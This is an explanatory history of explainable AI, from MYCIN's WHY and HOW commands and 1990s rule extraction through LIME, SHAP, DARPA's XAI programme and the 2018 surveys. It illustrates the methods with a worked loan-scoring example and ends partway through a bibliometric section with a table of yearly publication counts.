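# How explainable AI became a research field, and why it takes in privacy and accountability

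## What is explainable AI, and what came before it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is the research field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Researchers build methods for showing why a program refused a loan, flagged a scan or recommended a drug, and study whether these explanations help the people who receive them. The field took shape under this name between about 2016 and 2019, but much of what it studies is older. Programs with explanation facilities date from the 1970s, and the words "Explainable AI (XAI)" appeared in a 2004 paper. Writers on XAI also tend to discuss data privacy and accountability, although neither is a method of explanation.

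### The black-box problem

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants on two things, yearly income in thousands and the number of recent missed payments, with this formula:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1.0

The bank approves a loan if the applicant scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the bank refuses the loan.

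Anyone who has the formula can see how the applicant's details led to the refusal. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.04, and each missed payment subtracts 0.5, as much as 12.5 thousand of income adds. A model simple enough for people to understand directly like this is inherently interpretable. A short list of rules or a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) also qualifies.

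Suppose the bank now replaces the formula with a neural network. This kind of model passes its inputs through layers of simple calculating units and adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until its outputs fit past examples. A network with fifty inputs might have a hundred thousand weights, and printing them all would not help the bank's loan officers understand its decisions. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, explain that a network forms its own internal rules from data, with parameters that are "virtually incomprehensible for humans". They give the example of an image classifier, trained to tell dogs from wolves, that may label a dog a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A good accuracy score does not reveal this kind of mistake.

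A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen because the model is complex or because it is secret. If the bank never publishes its two-input formula, the formula is as much a black box to the refused applicant as the network would be. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does little to make a complex model easier to follow. Beaudouin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency can mean no more than releasing information as it stands, whereas an explanation usually has to turn that information into something a person can understand. Programs made of hand-written rules, like neural networks, can become too complex for anyone to follow.

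### Explaining a single decision

A bank that wants to avoid the problem can use only inherently interpretable models. If it keeps the network, it needs a separate method to explain the network's behaviour after training. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, compared the definitions in machine-learning papers and found that several authors reserve the word "explanation" for post-hoc accounts, while others use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

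The most common type of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. With the bank's formula the numbers need only arithmetic. The average applicant, say, has an income of 40 and 0.4 missed payments, and scores 0.4. The refused applicant scores 0.7 less, and the difference splits cleanly:

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the difference |
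|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.3 |
| Score | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |

On this account, income counted against the applicant slightly more than the missed payment did. But the result depends on who the applicant is compared with. If that is someone with the same income of 40 and a clean record, income still contributes −0.4 but the missed payment contributes −0.5. The missed payment now counts more, although the formula and the applicant being scored haven't changed. Whoever produces an attribution has to choose a reference point, and someone who reads only the final numbers may not know that a choice was made.

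When the model is not linear, there are no coefficients to multiply. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It creates variations on the refused applicant, with slightly different incomes and payment records, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the real applicant. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. On the bank's original formula, LIME would recover coefficients close to 0.04 and −0.5. On a more irregular model, the fitted formula holds only for cases similar to the applicant's, and the analyst decides how similar they must be.

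SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the bank adds a penalty of 0.2 for anyone who has both an income below 35 and at least one missed payment. The refused applicant now scores −0.5, which is 0.9 below the average applicant, and the penalty belongs to neither input alone. SHAP starts from the average applicant, switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over the possible orders. Switching income first lowers the score by 0.4. Switching it second, after missed payments, also triggers the penalty and lowers the score by 0.6. The attribution for income is the average, −0.5. For missed payments, the score falls by 0.3 or 0.5, which gives −0.4, and the attributions again add up to the whole difference. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders,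 so practical versions of SHAP use shortcuts or samples. They also usually average over many reference applicants instead of one.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change, rather than dividing up the output. With an income of 37.5, the applicant would have scored exactly 0 and the bank would have approved the loan. The bank would also have approved it if the applicant had the same income of 30 but no missed payment, which gives a score of 0.2. For a black box, a program searches for the smallest change of input that flips the decision, so someone must first decide how 7.5 thousand of income compares with one missed payment. The penalty in the SHAP example changes both attributions but leaves the counterfactual income at 37.5, because the penalty no longer applies at that level. An applicant who wants to know what to aim for and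 an auditor who wants to know how the model weighs its inputs could reasonably ask for different explanations.

Attributions and counterfactuals of this kind are local explanations, because they concern one decision. A global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour, as the bank's formula does. "Local" and "post hoc" mean different things, although Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms. The figures −0.4 and −0.3 are local but not post hoc, because they come straight from the formula without a separate explanation method. In the 1990s researchers were already producing post-hoc explanations that were global, covering entire neural networks.

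### Programs that displayed their own rules

Researchers were already actively studying explanation well before that, in expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules that people had written. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and which antimicrobial drugs to give. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*.

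The explanation facility began as a tool for programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE to help him find errors. It displayed the rule in use, written in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group realized that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. The group wrote a translation mechanism, and Randall Davis later turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

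*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which a physician uses both WHY and HOW. When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists what the consultation has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen), then gives the rule it is considering. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to why MYCIN needs the category. HOW moves down, to how a finding was established. For the oxygen finding, MYCIN names the rule responsible and its certainty. For the gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied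 the fact in answer to question 11.

Two design decisions made this possible. The programmers built every rule from a set of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so one mechanism could translate any rule, including rules added later. MYCIN also kept a "history tree" of each consultation, which recorded every goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded. Its explanations were extracts from this record, translated into English. A rule-based loan program could do the same, answering WHY with a rule such as "if the applicant has missed a payment and earns less than 37.5 thousand, refuse."

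The MYCIN group wanted explanations for reasons that are still familiar today: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They also noted that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, and so have to understand a recommendation before acting on it. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical consultation program, though the survey does not show whether explanations improved their decisions.

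### What the rules left out

MYCIN's limits became clear when William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He had expected a fairly simple engineering job. He recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanation facility did surprisingly little for a student, because it explained everything in terms of MYCIN's own rules and goals. His example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program contained neither fact, so MYCIN could display the rule but not explain why a physician should believe it.

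The order of MYCIN's questions was also opaque. The program tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when the authors had typed them in, so a student might wrongly suppose that a question about alcoholism came before one about steroids for some medical reason. When the project asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or produced slow and tentative rationalizations.

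William Swartout had found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program built at M.I.T. to recommend doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask their questions aloud. One asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction. Swartout knew the reason, which was that the patient was about to have surgery, and surgery can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's explanation routines could not give that reason. They could only describe each step of the calculation, including the bookkeeping, because the programmer knew what justified the steps but had not put that knowledge into the program. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

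He also considered the easier alternative of attaching ready-made English text to each part of the program. But a programmer can change the code and forget to update the text, which then describes a program that no longer exists. Explanations derived from the code are at least guaranteed to match it. The question of whether an explanation is true to the thing it explains had thus come up by 1981, and it is harder to answer for a post-hoc explanation of a neural network.

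Swartout's own solution, XPLAIN, wrote the consulting program itself from facts about the domain and general principles of treatment, and recorded how it derived each step. When a physician asked "why", the system could then trace the step back to the principle behind it. The approach grew into the Explainable Expert Systems project, whose name follows the title of a conference paper, *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985). *Explanations in knowledge systems* (1991) is the main statement of the framework, which Swartout, Paris and Moore developed under the Strategic Computing Initiative of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military research agency whose 2017 programme was named XAI.

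In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, Paris names the lack of a "design record" as one of the basic flaws of earlier systems. Her demonstration program advised users on how to improve LISP code. A conventional system would have contained a rule to replace the command `setq` with `setf`, without the reason for it. The new framework stored the facts behind that advice: `setf` is the more general construct, and replacing a construct with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. Because the system kept the derivation, it could give the reason along with the advice. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree with this reason, but she counts that in favour of the method, since users who can see the rationale can reject it. The method was laborious because someone had to spell out the concepts, facts and general plans before the system could derive anything.

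### Why this did not carry over to learned models

MYCIN's WHY command worked because it showed the physician the same rule that the program had used to reach its conclusion, in a different notation. A person had written that rule using terms such as "gram stain". A neural network contains no rules written in such terms. A full record of the bank's network processing the refused applicant would be a list of multiplications and additions. No template could turn that list into sentences, because a unit in the middle of the network need not correspond to anything a loan officer has a word for.

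The design record fails for a different reason. Swartout and Paris could store the reasons behind a program because its programmers had reasons for their design choices. Training adjusts a network's weights until its errors on past loans are small, and nobody decides what any single weight should be. The bank can document which data it used and why, but that explains the training, not why the bank refused a particular loan.

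Researchers on neural networks knew that this was a handicap. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a 1993 warning by Gerald Peterson that neural networks would not be used in critical applications until people were convinced that they could trust them, which he thought required understanding their inner workings. Baron already called them "black boxes" in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) thought it increasingly apparent that such networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

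Their survey covers the decade's main response, rule extraction, which was an attempt to recover from a trained network the kind of rules an expert system would have had from the start. The methods differed in how far they looked inside the network. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, built rules from the domain into their networks before training, which left some readable structure to recover afterward. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, used validity interval analysis, which tests a proposed if-then rule by working out what ranges of values the network's units can take when the rule's conditions hold. In the bank's case, this could show whether the network ever approves an applicant who earns less than 25 thousand and has missed two payments.

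A third method, TREPAN, relied less on the network's internals. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik described an algorithm that queried the network and grew a decision tree to imitate its responses. Applied to the bank, it would submit invented applicants, record which ones the network approved, and produce a tree with questions such as "income under 37.5?" near the top. The tree is a global post-hoc explanation in the present sense. LIME also probes a model from outside and fits something simpler to its outputs, but it does so to explain a single decision.

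Craven and Shavlik judged their trees partly by fidelity, meaning how closely the tree agrees with the network, and reported that the trees had high fidelity while remaining comprehensible. But if a tree matched the bank's network on 95 applicants out of 100, it would misreport the network's decision for the other five, and an applicant reading the tree could not tell whether she was one of them. MYCIN's explanations did not have this problem, though they had many others. In his doctoral thesis, which developed TREPAN further, Craven (1996) still described the models that networks learn as "notoriously difficult to understand".

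### The name "explainable AI" in 2004

The name "explainable AI" came from the older tradition of systems built on hand-written knowledge. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used it for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained U.S. Army officers to lead a light infantry company in urban combat. They did not claim to have coined the term, and they cited MYCIN and the Explainable Expert Systems work among their influences. The trainee commanded about 120 simulated soldiers, and the program broke each order down into smaller tasks. For example, it split "clear the building" into "secure the perimeter" and "assault the building", and then into tasks for floors and rooms. As the software grew more complex, trainees could lose track of how their orders led to what the soldiers did, and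 might blame the program for their own mistakes.

The explanation feature logged thousands or tens of thousands of entries for each mission. In the review after the mission, the trainee could click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of five questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organization, numbers and ammunition. The feature answered in English by filling in templates from the log. Earlier versions also covered smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep trainees' attention on their platoons and partly because the explanations had revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

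Van Lent and colleagues also cite Debrief, a 1994 program that recalled the state of a simulated pilot at the moment of a decision, altered parts of that state, and observed which alterations changed the decision, much as a counterfactual method does with a loan application. Full Spectrum Command could not do this. Its developers also acknowledged a deeper limit, the same one Clancey had found in MYCIN twenty years earlier. The program stored how to carry out each task but not why, so it could not tell a trainee the point of securing the perimeter before the assault. Nor could the developers say how well the explanations worked. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60 percent of the soldiers rated its training value as high, but the results did not mention the explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues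 in van Lent's group, used the name "explainable AI" for another tool, which let trainees question the participants in a tactical simulation. The group was working on connecting it to an automated tutor.

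## What brought researchers together under this name between 2016 and 2018?

The name "explainable AI" did not catch on in 2004, and research on explanation continued in separate groups, each with its own vocabulary. People who built recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) studied how to justify a suggestion, researchers in AI planning studied how to make a robot's plan understandable, and many machine-learning researchers wrote about "interpretability". Between 2016 and 2018, many of these researchers adopted a common name, met at the same workshops and began to cite the same surveys. DARPA popularized the name and paid for some of the work, but the technical revival had begun before its programme started.

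### Deep learning and explanation tools for any model

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, one with many layers, in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Earlier programs had mostly looked for visual features that people had designed, but this network learned its own. Over the next few years deep networks also took the lead in speech recognition and translation. Developers who wanted the most accurate model now often had to choose one whose workings they could not follow.

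Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of explanation research to 2016. The causes they name include the deep-learning community's need for tools, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and demand from industrial customers. A manufacturer may need certification to sell a safety-critical system, and a customer may want explanations as part of the validation that certification requires. This commercial demand seldom appears in histories of the field, perhaps because it led to fewer publications.

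Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released SHAP in 2017. LIME works on any model that an analyst can run repeatedly, whereas many rule-extraction methods of the 1990s worked only on particular kinds of neural network. A bank and a hospital with different models could therefore use the same software and discuss its faults in the same terms.

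### DARPA's programme

DARPA announced its XAI programme in August 2016 and started it in May 2017 with four years of funding. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the agency defined explainable AI as systems that can give the person using them the reasons for what they do, show what they are good and bad at, and indicate how they will behave in future. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand the systems through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation.

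The user in this definition is someone who works with the system. Gunning and Aha's examples are an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's recommendations to pursue, and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. In the bank, the user would be the loan officer rather than the refused applicant. The definition mentions neither privacy nor accountability. But Gunning (2017) collected 14 news articles from that year in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and one headline described "DARPA's mission to make an accountable AI".

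The agency organized the technical work around three strategies. Under the first, deep explanation, researchers modified neural networks to learn more explainable features or to produce explanations themselves. A team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units were active, the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Another approach was to train a second network to write the explanation. One of Gunning's slides shows the sort of sentence this might produce, identifying a bird as a downy woodpecker because of its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown.

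The woodpecker sentence has the same weakness as Swartout's ready-made explanatory texts. Gunning and Aha note that a second network could generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features the first network had learned. The sentence might then describe the bird correctly but be wrong about why the network recognized it.

The second strategy was to learn models that were interpretable from the start. An early example was the Bayesian rule list, an ordered list of if-then rules learned from data, each with a probability. The bank's list might first give the chance of default for applicants who have missed two payments, then for applicants with low incomes. The team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on related models that combined logic with probability, and used them to recognize activities in videos of people cooking.

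The third strategy, model induction, was to treat any existing model as a black box and experiment on it to infer an approximate explainable model. Gunning and Aha cite Ribeiro's work as their example, and Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN would also fit. Researchers at Charles River Analytics looked a little further inside the model, searching for how a network represented concepts that people use. They then systematically included or removed those concepts and recorded the effect on the output, trying the method on a program that detects pedestrians. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported the programme manager's caveat that an induced model may not be the exact algorithm in the black box.

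DARPA justified the whole portfolio by an apparent tension between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate this tension with a chart that ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and the reverse for decision trees. They call the chart "notional", and it contains no measurements. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) still cite Gunning and Aha, among others, when they write that interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes.

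### The user studies and what they found

Eleven teams developed systems. Three worked only on autonomy (explaining the behaviour of drones, vehicles or game-playing programs), five only on data analytics (explaining classifications of images, video and text), and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory acted as independent evaluator.

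DARPA wanted experiments with people because, in Gunning and Aha's view, the effectiveness of an explanation depends on how it helps its users. In the evaluation framework, people did a task under four conditions: with the explainable system giving no explanations, with the same system explaining everything it did, with the same system giving partial explanations, and with a state-of-the-art conventional system. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because the underlying system is the same. Comparing the explainable system with the conventional one shows whether a team sacrificed accuracy to make its system explainable.

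The teams then measured separately whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do in new situations, performed the task better, and knew when to distrust the system. An explanation that does well on one of these measures can do poorly on another. For example, a loan officer might find an explanation clear and satisfying and, for that reason, accept a mistaken refusal that she would otherwise have questioned.

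Early results varied. Gunning and Aha report that SRI International's explanations, which combined written justifications with visual evidence, substantially improved users' performance in initial studies. At Oregon State University, Margaret Burnett's group tested two kinds of explanation for a game-playing program. One highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced a decision, and the other showed the rewards the program expected from its options. The group compared four configurations of the two and found that none was clearly best. Methods were also difficult to rank across teams, because each team chose its own test problem in the first phase.

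In a 2021 retrospective on the programme, Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. They found that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and in unusual cases. They also wrote that there was no universal solution because different users need different explanations, much as a doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

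The finding about preference is the broadest of these and also the least informative, because people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. The finding that explanations help most when the system is wrong is more useful, because it suggests that an experiment in which the AI is nearly always right will miss much of their value. The programme's lasting products were these experiments and the software collection that DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* had promised as its final delivery.

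### Workshops with a shared name

In August 2017 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Melbourne hosted a workshop called "Explainable AI". It had close links to DARPA's programme. The workshop's website was on the personal page of David Aha, Gunning's co-author. Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme. Trevor Darrell, who led the programme's Berkeley team, was an invited speaker.

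But the speakers came from well beyond the programme. Darrell, in *Deep Learning for Perception, Action, and Explanation*, described networks trained to give explanations in natural language. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, treated explanation as a way to bring a person's model of a situation closer to the one an agent uses to plan. Barry Smyth spoke about recommendations. Freddy Lecue of Accenture described finding and explaining abnormal items in more than 80 million lines of employees' travel expenses. Of these four, only Darrell was concerned mainly with explaining neural networks. The name was broad enough for all of them, which helped the field grow but left its boundaries vague.

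*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), a workshop submission critical of its own field, argued that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. To test whether these researchers were neglecting the social and behavioural sciences, its authors surveyed articles from the workshop's own list of related work. They called the survey illustrative, not comprehensive, but thought its results were typical of other papers they had read. DARPA had anticipated some of this criticism by hiring a team of psychologists, though this was only one of twelve teams.

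Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile been meeting under a different name, "interpretability". The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted its first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning in June 2016, before DARPA announced its programme. The 2017 edition took place in Sydney ten days before the Melbourne workshop. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) includes papers such as "A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures". The organizers kept the word "interpretability" in 2018, when the workshop's panel included Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of inherently interpretable models. DARPA's researchers also took part in machine-learning meetings. Alan Fern and Fuxin Li, both on its Oregon State team, contributed work to a 2017 workshop on interpreting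 and visualizing deep learning at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then known as NIPS).

Smaller meetings show how the new name spread. The organizers of a 2017 *Special Session on Explainability of Learning Machines* thought it was "the perfect time" for such an event and cited DARPA's open call as one sign of recent interest. In Dundee, Pereira-Fariña and Reed (2017) gathered papers for the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence (XCI 2017)* under the auspices of a group that studies how computers generate language. An Italian workshop, CEx 2017, cited liability and responsibility as one reason people were demanding comprehensible systems.

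The clearest case of researchers applying the new name to older work comes from fuzzy systems, whose rules use graded terms, so an income can be "low" to a degree. These researchers had organized nine events since 2009, mainly on how to keep such rules interpretable. For the IPMU 2018 conference, they called their session "Advances on Explainable Artificial Intelligence" and described it as going a step beyond the earlier events. Some of the field's apparent growth in 2018 must therefore be existing work under a new label.

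The Melbourne workshop became a series. In the call for the second edition, *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, Magazzeni (2018) described XAI systems as giving users insight into models and decisions to help them perform better on a related task. The example was a delivery drone explaining itself to its remote operator. This is close to DARPA's conception, which also emphasized performance and had a similar kind of user in mind. Aha was still welcoming participants to the workshop in January 2021, and IJCAI scheduled another edition for August 2025.

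### The route through fairness and accountability

The people affected by automated decisions entered the discussion mainly through another series of meetings. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in 2014. Its participants worried that programs that screened job applicants, set insurance prices or scored defendants might discriminate, and they wanted to know who would be accountable if they did. They wanted transparency so that people could criticize institutions, whereas DARPA wanted it to help operators make better use of machines.

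The workshops led to a full conference, FAT*, which first met at New York University in February 2018. Lawyers and social scientists took part alongside computer scientists. The programme had one session on interpretability and explainability and another on online discrimination and privacy, so the same meeting covered privacy, accountability and explanation, though research on these topics did not share a method. In the first of these sessions, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles discussed whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The organizers later renamed the conference FAccT.

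Much of the work at FAT* did not involve explaining models. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented tests of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only photographs and the programs' answers to open the companies' products to public criticism. This was an audit, which *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) distinguishes from explanation because an audit investigates a system's behaviour without requiring details of its design.

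### The surveys of 2018

By 2018 enough work had appeared under these various names to make surveys useful. Four surveys gave newcomers a common reading list, though their criteria for what to include differed.

Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* was the broadest survey. They traced the term XAI to van Lent's group and observed that the term referred to a movement and its initiatives more than to a formal technical concept. They identified two prominent groups of researchers, the academics of FAT* and those funded by DARPA. They also gave four reasons for explaining an AI system: to justify its results, control it, improve it and discover something new. Justifying results included having an auditable way to defend decisions as fair, and complying with the GDPR. They thus presented accountability as both a purpose of the field and a concern of one of its main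 groups.

Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, sorted methods by the problem each one solves. With the bank's network, an analyst might want to explain the whole model, explain one refusal, or inspect a particular property, such as how the score responds to income. Alternatively, the bank could replace the network with a transparent model. The survey brought the rule extraction of the 1990s and tools such as LIME into one scheme, which presented TREPAN and LIME as solutions to related problems. Guidotti and colleagues listed fairness and privacy as further properties that a good model should have, and by privacy they meant that the model should not reveal sensitive information about people. They did not use either property to classify explanations.

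Leilani Gilpin and colleagues focused most closely on neural networks. In *Explaining Explanations*, they separated methods that explain how a network processes an input, methods that explain what its internal parts represent, and networks built to produce explanations. They wanted explanations to be both interpretable and complete, but pointed out that these goals conflict, because the most complete description of a network is its full set of calculations and the easiest to understand leaves most of them out. Their categories did not include privacy, and they described auditing as something that an explainable system should make possible.

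Mohseni and colleagues, who first circulated their survey in 2018, paid more attention to people. They started with 40 papers from machine learning, visualization and human-computer interaction, found 80 more through citations and searches, and then added 80 from conferences and journals to balance the disciplines. The 200 papers included work on algorithmic fairness and on recommendation. Mohseni and colleagues wrote that XAI could help make AI accountable and called transparency essential for holding organizations responsible. The published version also lists privacy awareness as a design goal for ordinary users, who might learn from an explanation how a system uses their data. Guidotti and colleagues' survey instead treats privacy as a requirement for the model itself.

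This last survey has a funding link to the DARPA programme. Eric Ragan, one of the survey's three authors, belonged to two of the programme's teams. The survey organizes evaluation around goals and measures such as users' mental models, trust and task performance, much as the programme did.

By 2018, the literature already included privacy and accountability as reasons for explanation, as other qualities that a system should have, or as the concerns of a neighbouring community. None of the four surveys presented either as a technique for explaining models. Gilpin and colleagues described a smaller field than Adadi and Berrada did.

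### Did three events create the field?

A common account, found for example in an Encyclopedia.pub entry, attributes the growth of XAI to three events: DARPA funded its programme in early 2017, the Chinese government released a plan for AI development in the middle of that year, and the GDPR gave Europeans a "right to explanation" in mid-2018. As evidence, the entry cites publication counts and the timing of the events. But deep learning and the new explanation tools were spreading in the same years, so timing alone cannot separate their effects from those of the three events.

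There is much better evidence for DARPA. It paid twelve teams, its staff and contractors helped run the early workshops and took part in them, and the organizers of an outside event cited its call. The match between its vocabulary and that of the IJCAI series is also unlikely to be a coincidence. But DARPA cannot have started the technical work. Gunning and Aha themselves say that the three strategies built on promising research at the time, and both FAT/ML and the ICML workshop predate the programme's announcement. If DARPA had called its programme "interpretable AI", much of the same research would probably have gone ahead under that name.

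The GDPR is also connected to the research, but from an earlier date than Encyclopedia.pub gives. Researchers began responding to the regulation soon after the EU adopted it in April 2016, well before it began to apply in May 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman presented a paper on the regulation and a right to explanation at the ICML workshop in June 2016, two months before DARPA announced its programme. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations with the regulation explicitly in mind, so the debate about the law contributed a method as well as a justification for research. It is harder to say how much of the later work the GDPR caused, because a paper can cite a law in its introduction without being influenced by it.

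There is little evidence that China's plan helped to create the field. In a passage on machine-learning theory, the plan calls for AI with high interpretability and a strong ability to generalize, which is evidence that the Chinese government shared the concern. However, Encyclopedia.pub describes the plan only as encouraging "high and strong extensibility", which does not mention explanation, and identifies no research group, workshop or method that resulted from it. Beaudouin and colleagues do not include the plan among their causes of the revival. It may have directed money to Chinese laboratories, but grant records or papers would be needed to show that it contributed to the field's creation.

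## Do publication records support 2018 as the starting date?

Publication records support 2018 as the year when the number of papers using the name "explainable AI" (XAI) began to grow, but not as the year when the research began. Searches for related words such as "interpretable" find a longer and more gradual history, and citation studies show that many of the groups now counted as XAI still rarely cited one another several years later. These findings come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations. The starting date found in such a study depends heavily on the search terms.

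### What would show that a field exists

Researchers can work on the same problem for years without forming a field if they do not meet or read each other's papers. Signs of a field include a shared name for the work, regular workshops or journals, dedicated funding, surveys that introduce newcomers to the literature, and citations between the groups involved. By the end of 2018, XAI had the name, the workshops, funding from DARPA and the surveys. It is harder to tell from a history of events whether the groups also cited one another, so citation data are most useful for that question.

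A discipline is more than a field because it usually has its own university departments, degrees and journals, and XAI's publications show little sign of these. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that the 1,521 documents they analysed came from 589 journals, conferences and other sources. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, describes sizeable communities in many disciplines that do not often interact or publish in the same places.

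### Counting papers that use the name

The simplest test is to count papers containing the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports a search for it in Web of Science, a large index of journals and conference proceedings. The search found one paper a year in 2004, 2005 and 2006, two in 2017, and 22 in 2018, followed by rapid growth.

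These numbers make 2018 look like a beginning, but they undercount earlier work. They include only two papers from 2017, when DARPA's programme and the IJCAI workshop were already under way. Many workshop papers and preprints never appear in Web of Science. Those that become journal articles can take a year or more to be published, so some of the 2018 papers report work from 2016 and 2017.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, put the change a year earlier. In December 2019 they searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, another large index, and plotted the yearly counts for several terms. They saw a need for interpretable models throughout the period, but concluded that interest in techniques for explaining AI spread through the research community only from 2017. They read this date off a chart without testing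 it statistically.

A longer series shows why such readings differ. Matos, Lousã and Morais (2025), in *Security and Privacy in Explainable AI*, counted papers in the Lens database that combined a term such as "explainable AI" or "model interpretability" with a term such as "security" or "privacy". They found 8,099 for the years 2010 to 2025. The series covers only part of XAI, but it gives a figure for every year:

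| Year | Papers | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 2017 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 73 | 3.2 |
| 2019 | 143 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 323 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 648 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 939 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 995 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 1,530 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 3,367 | 2.2 |

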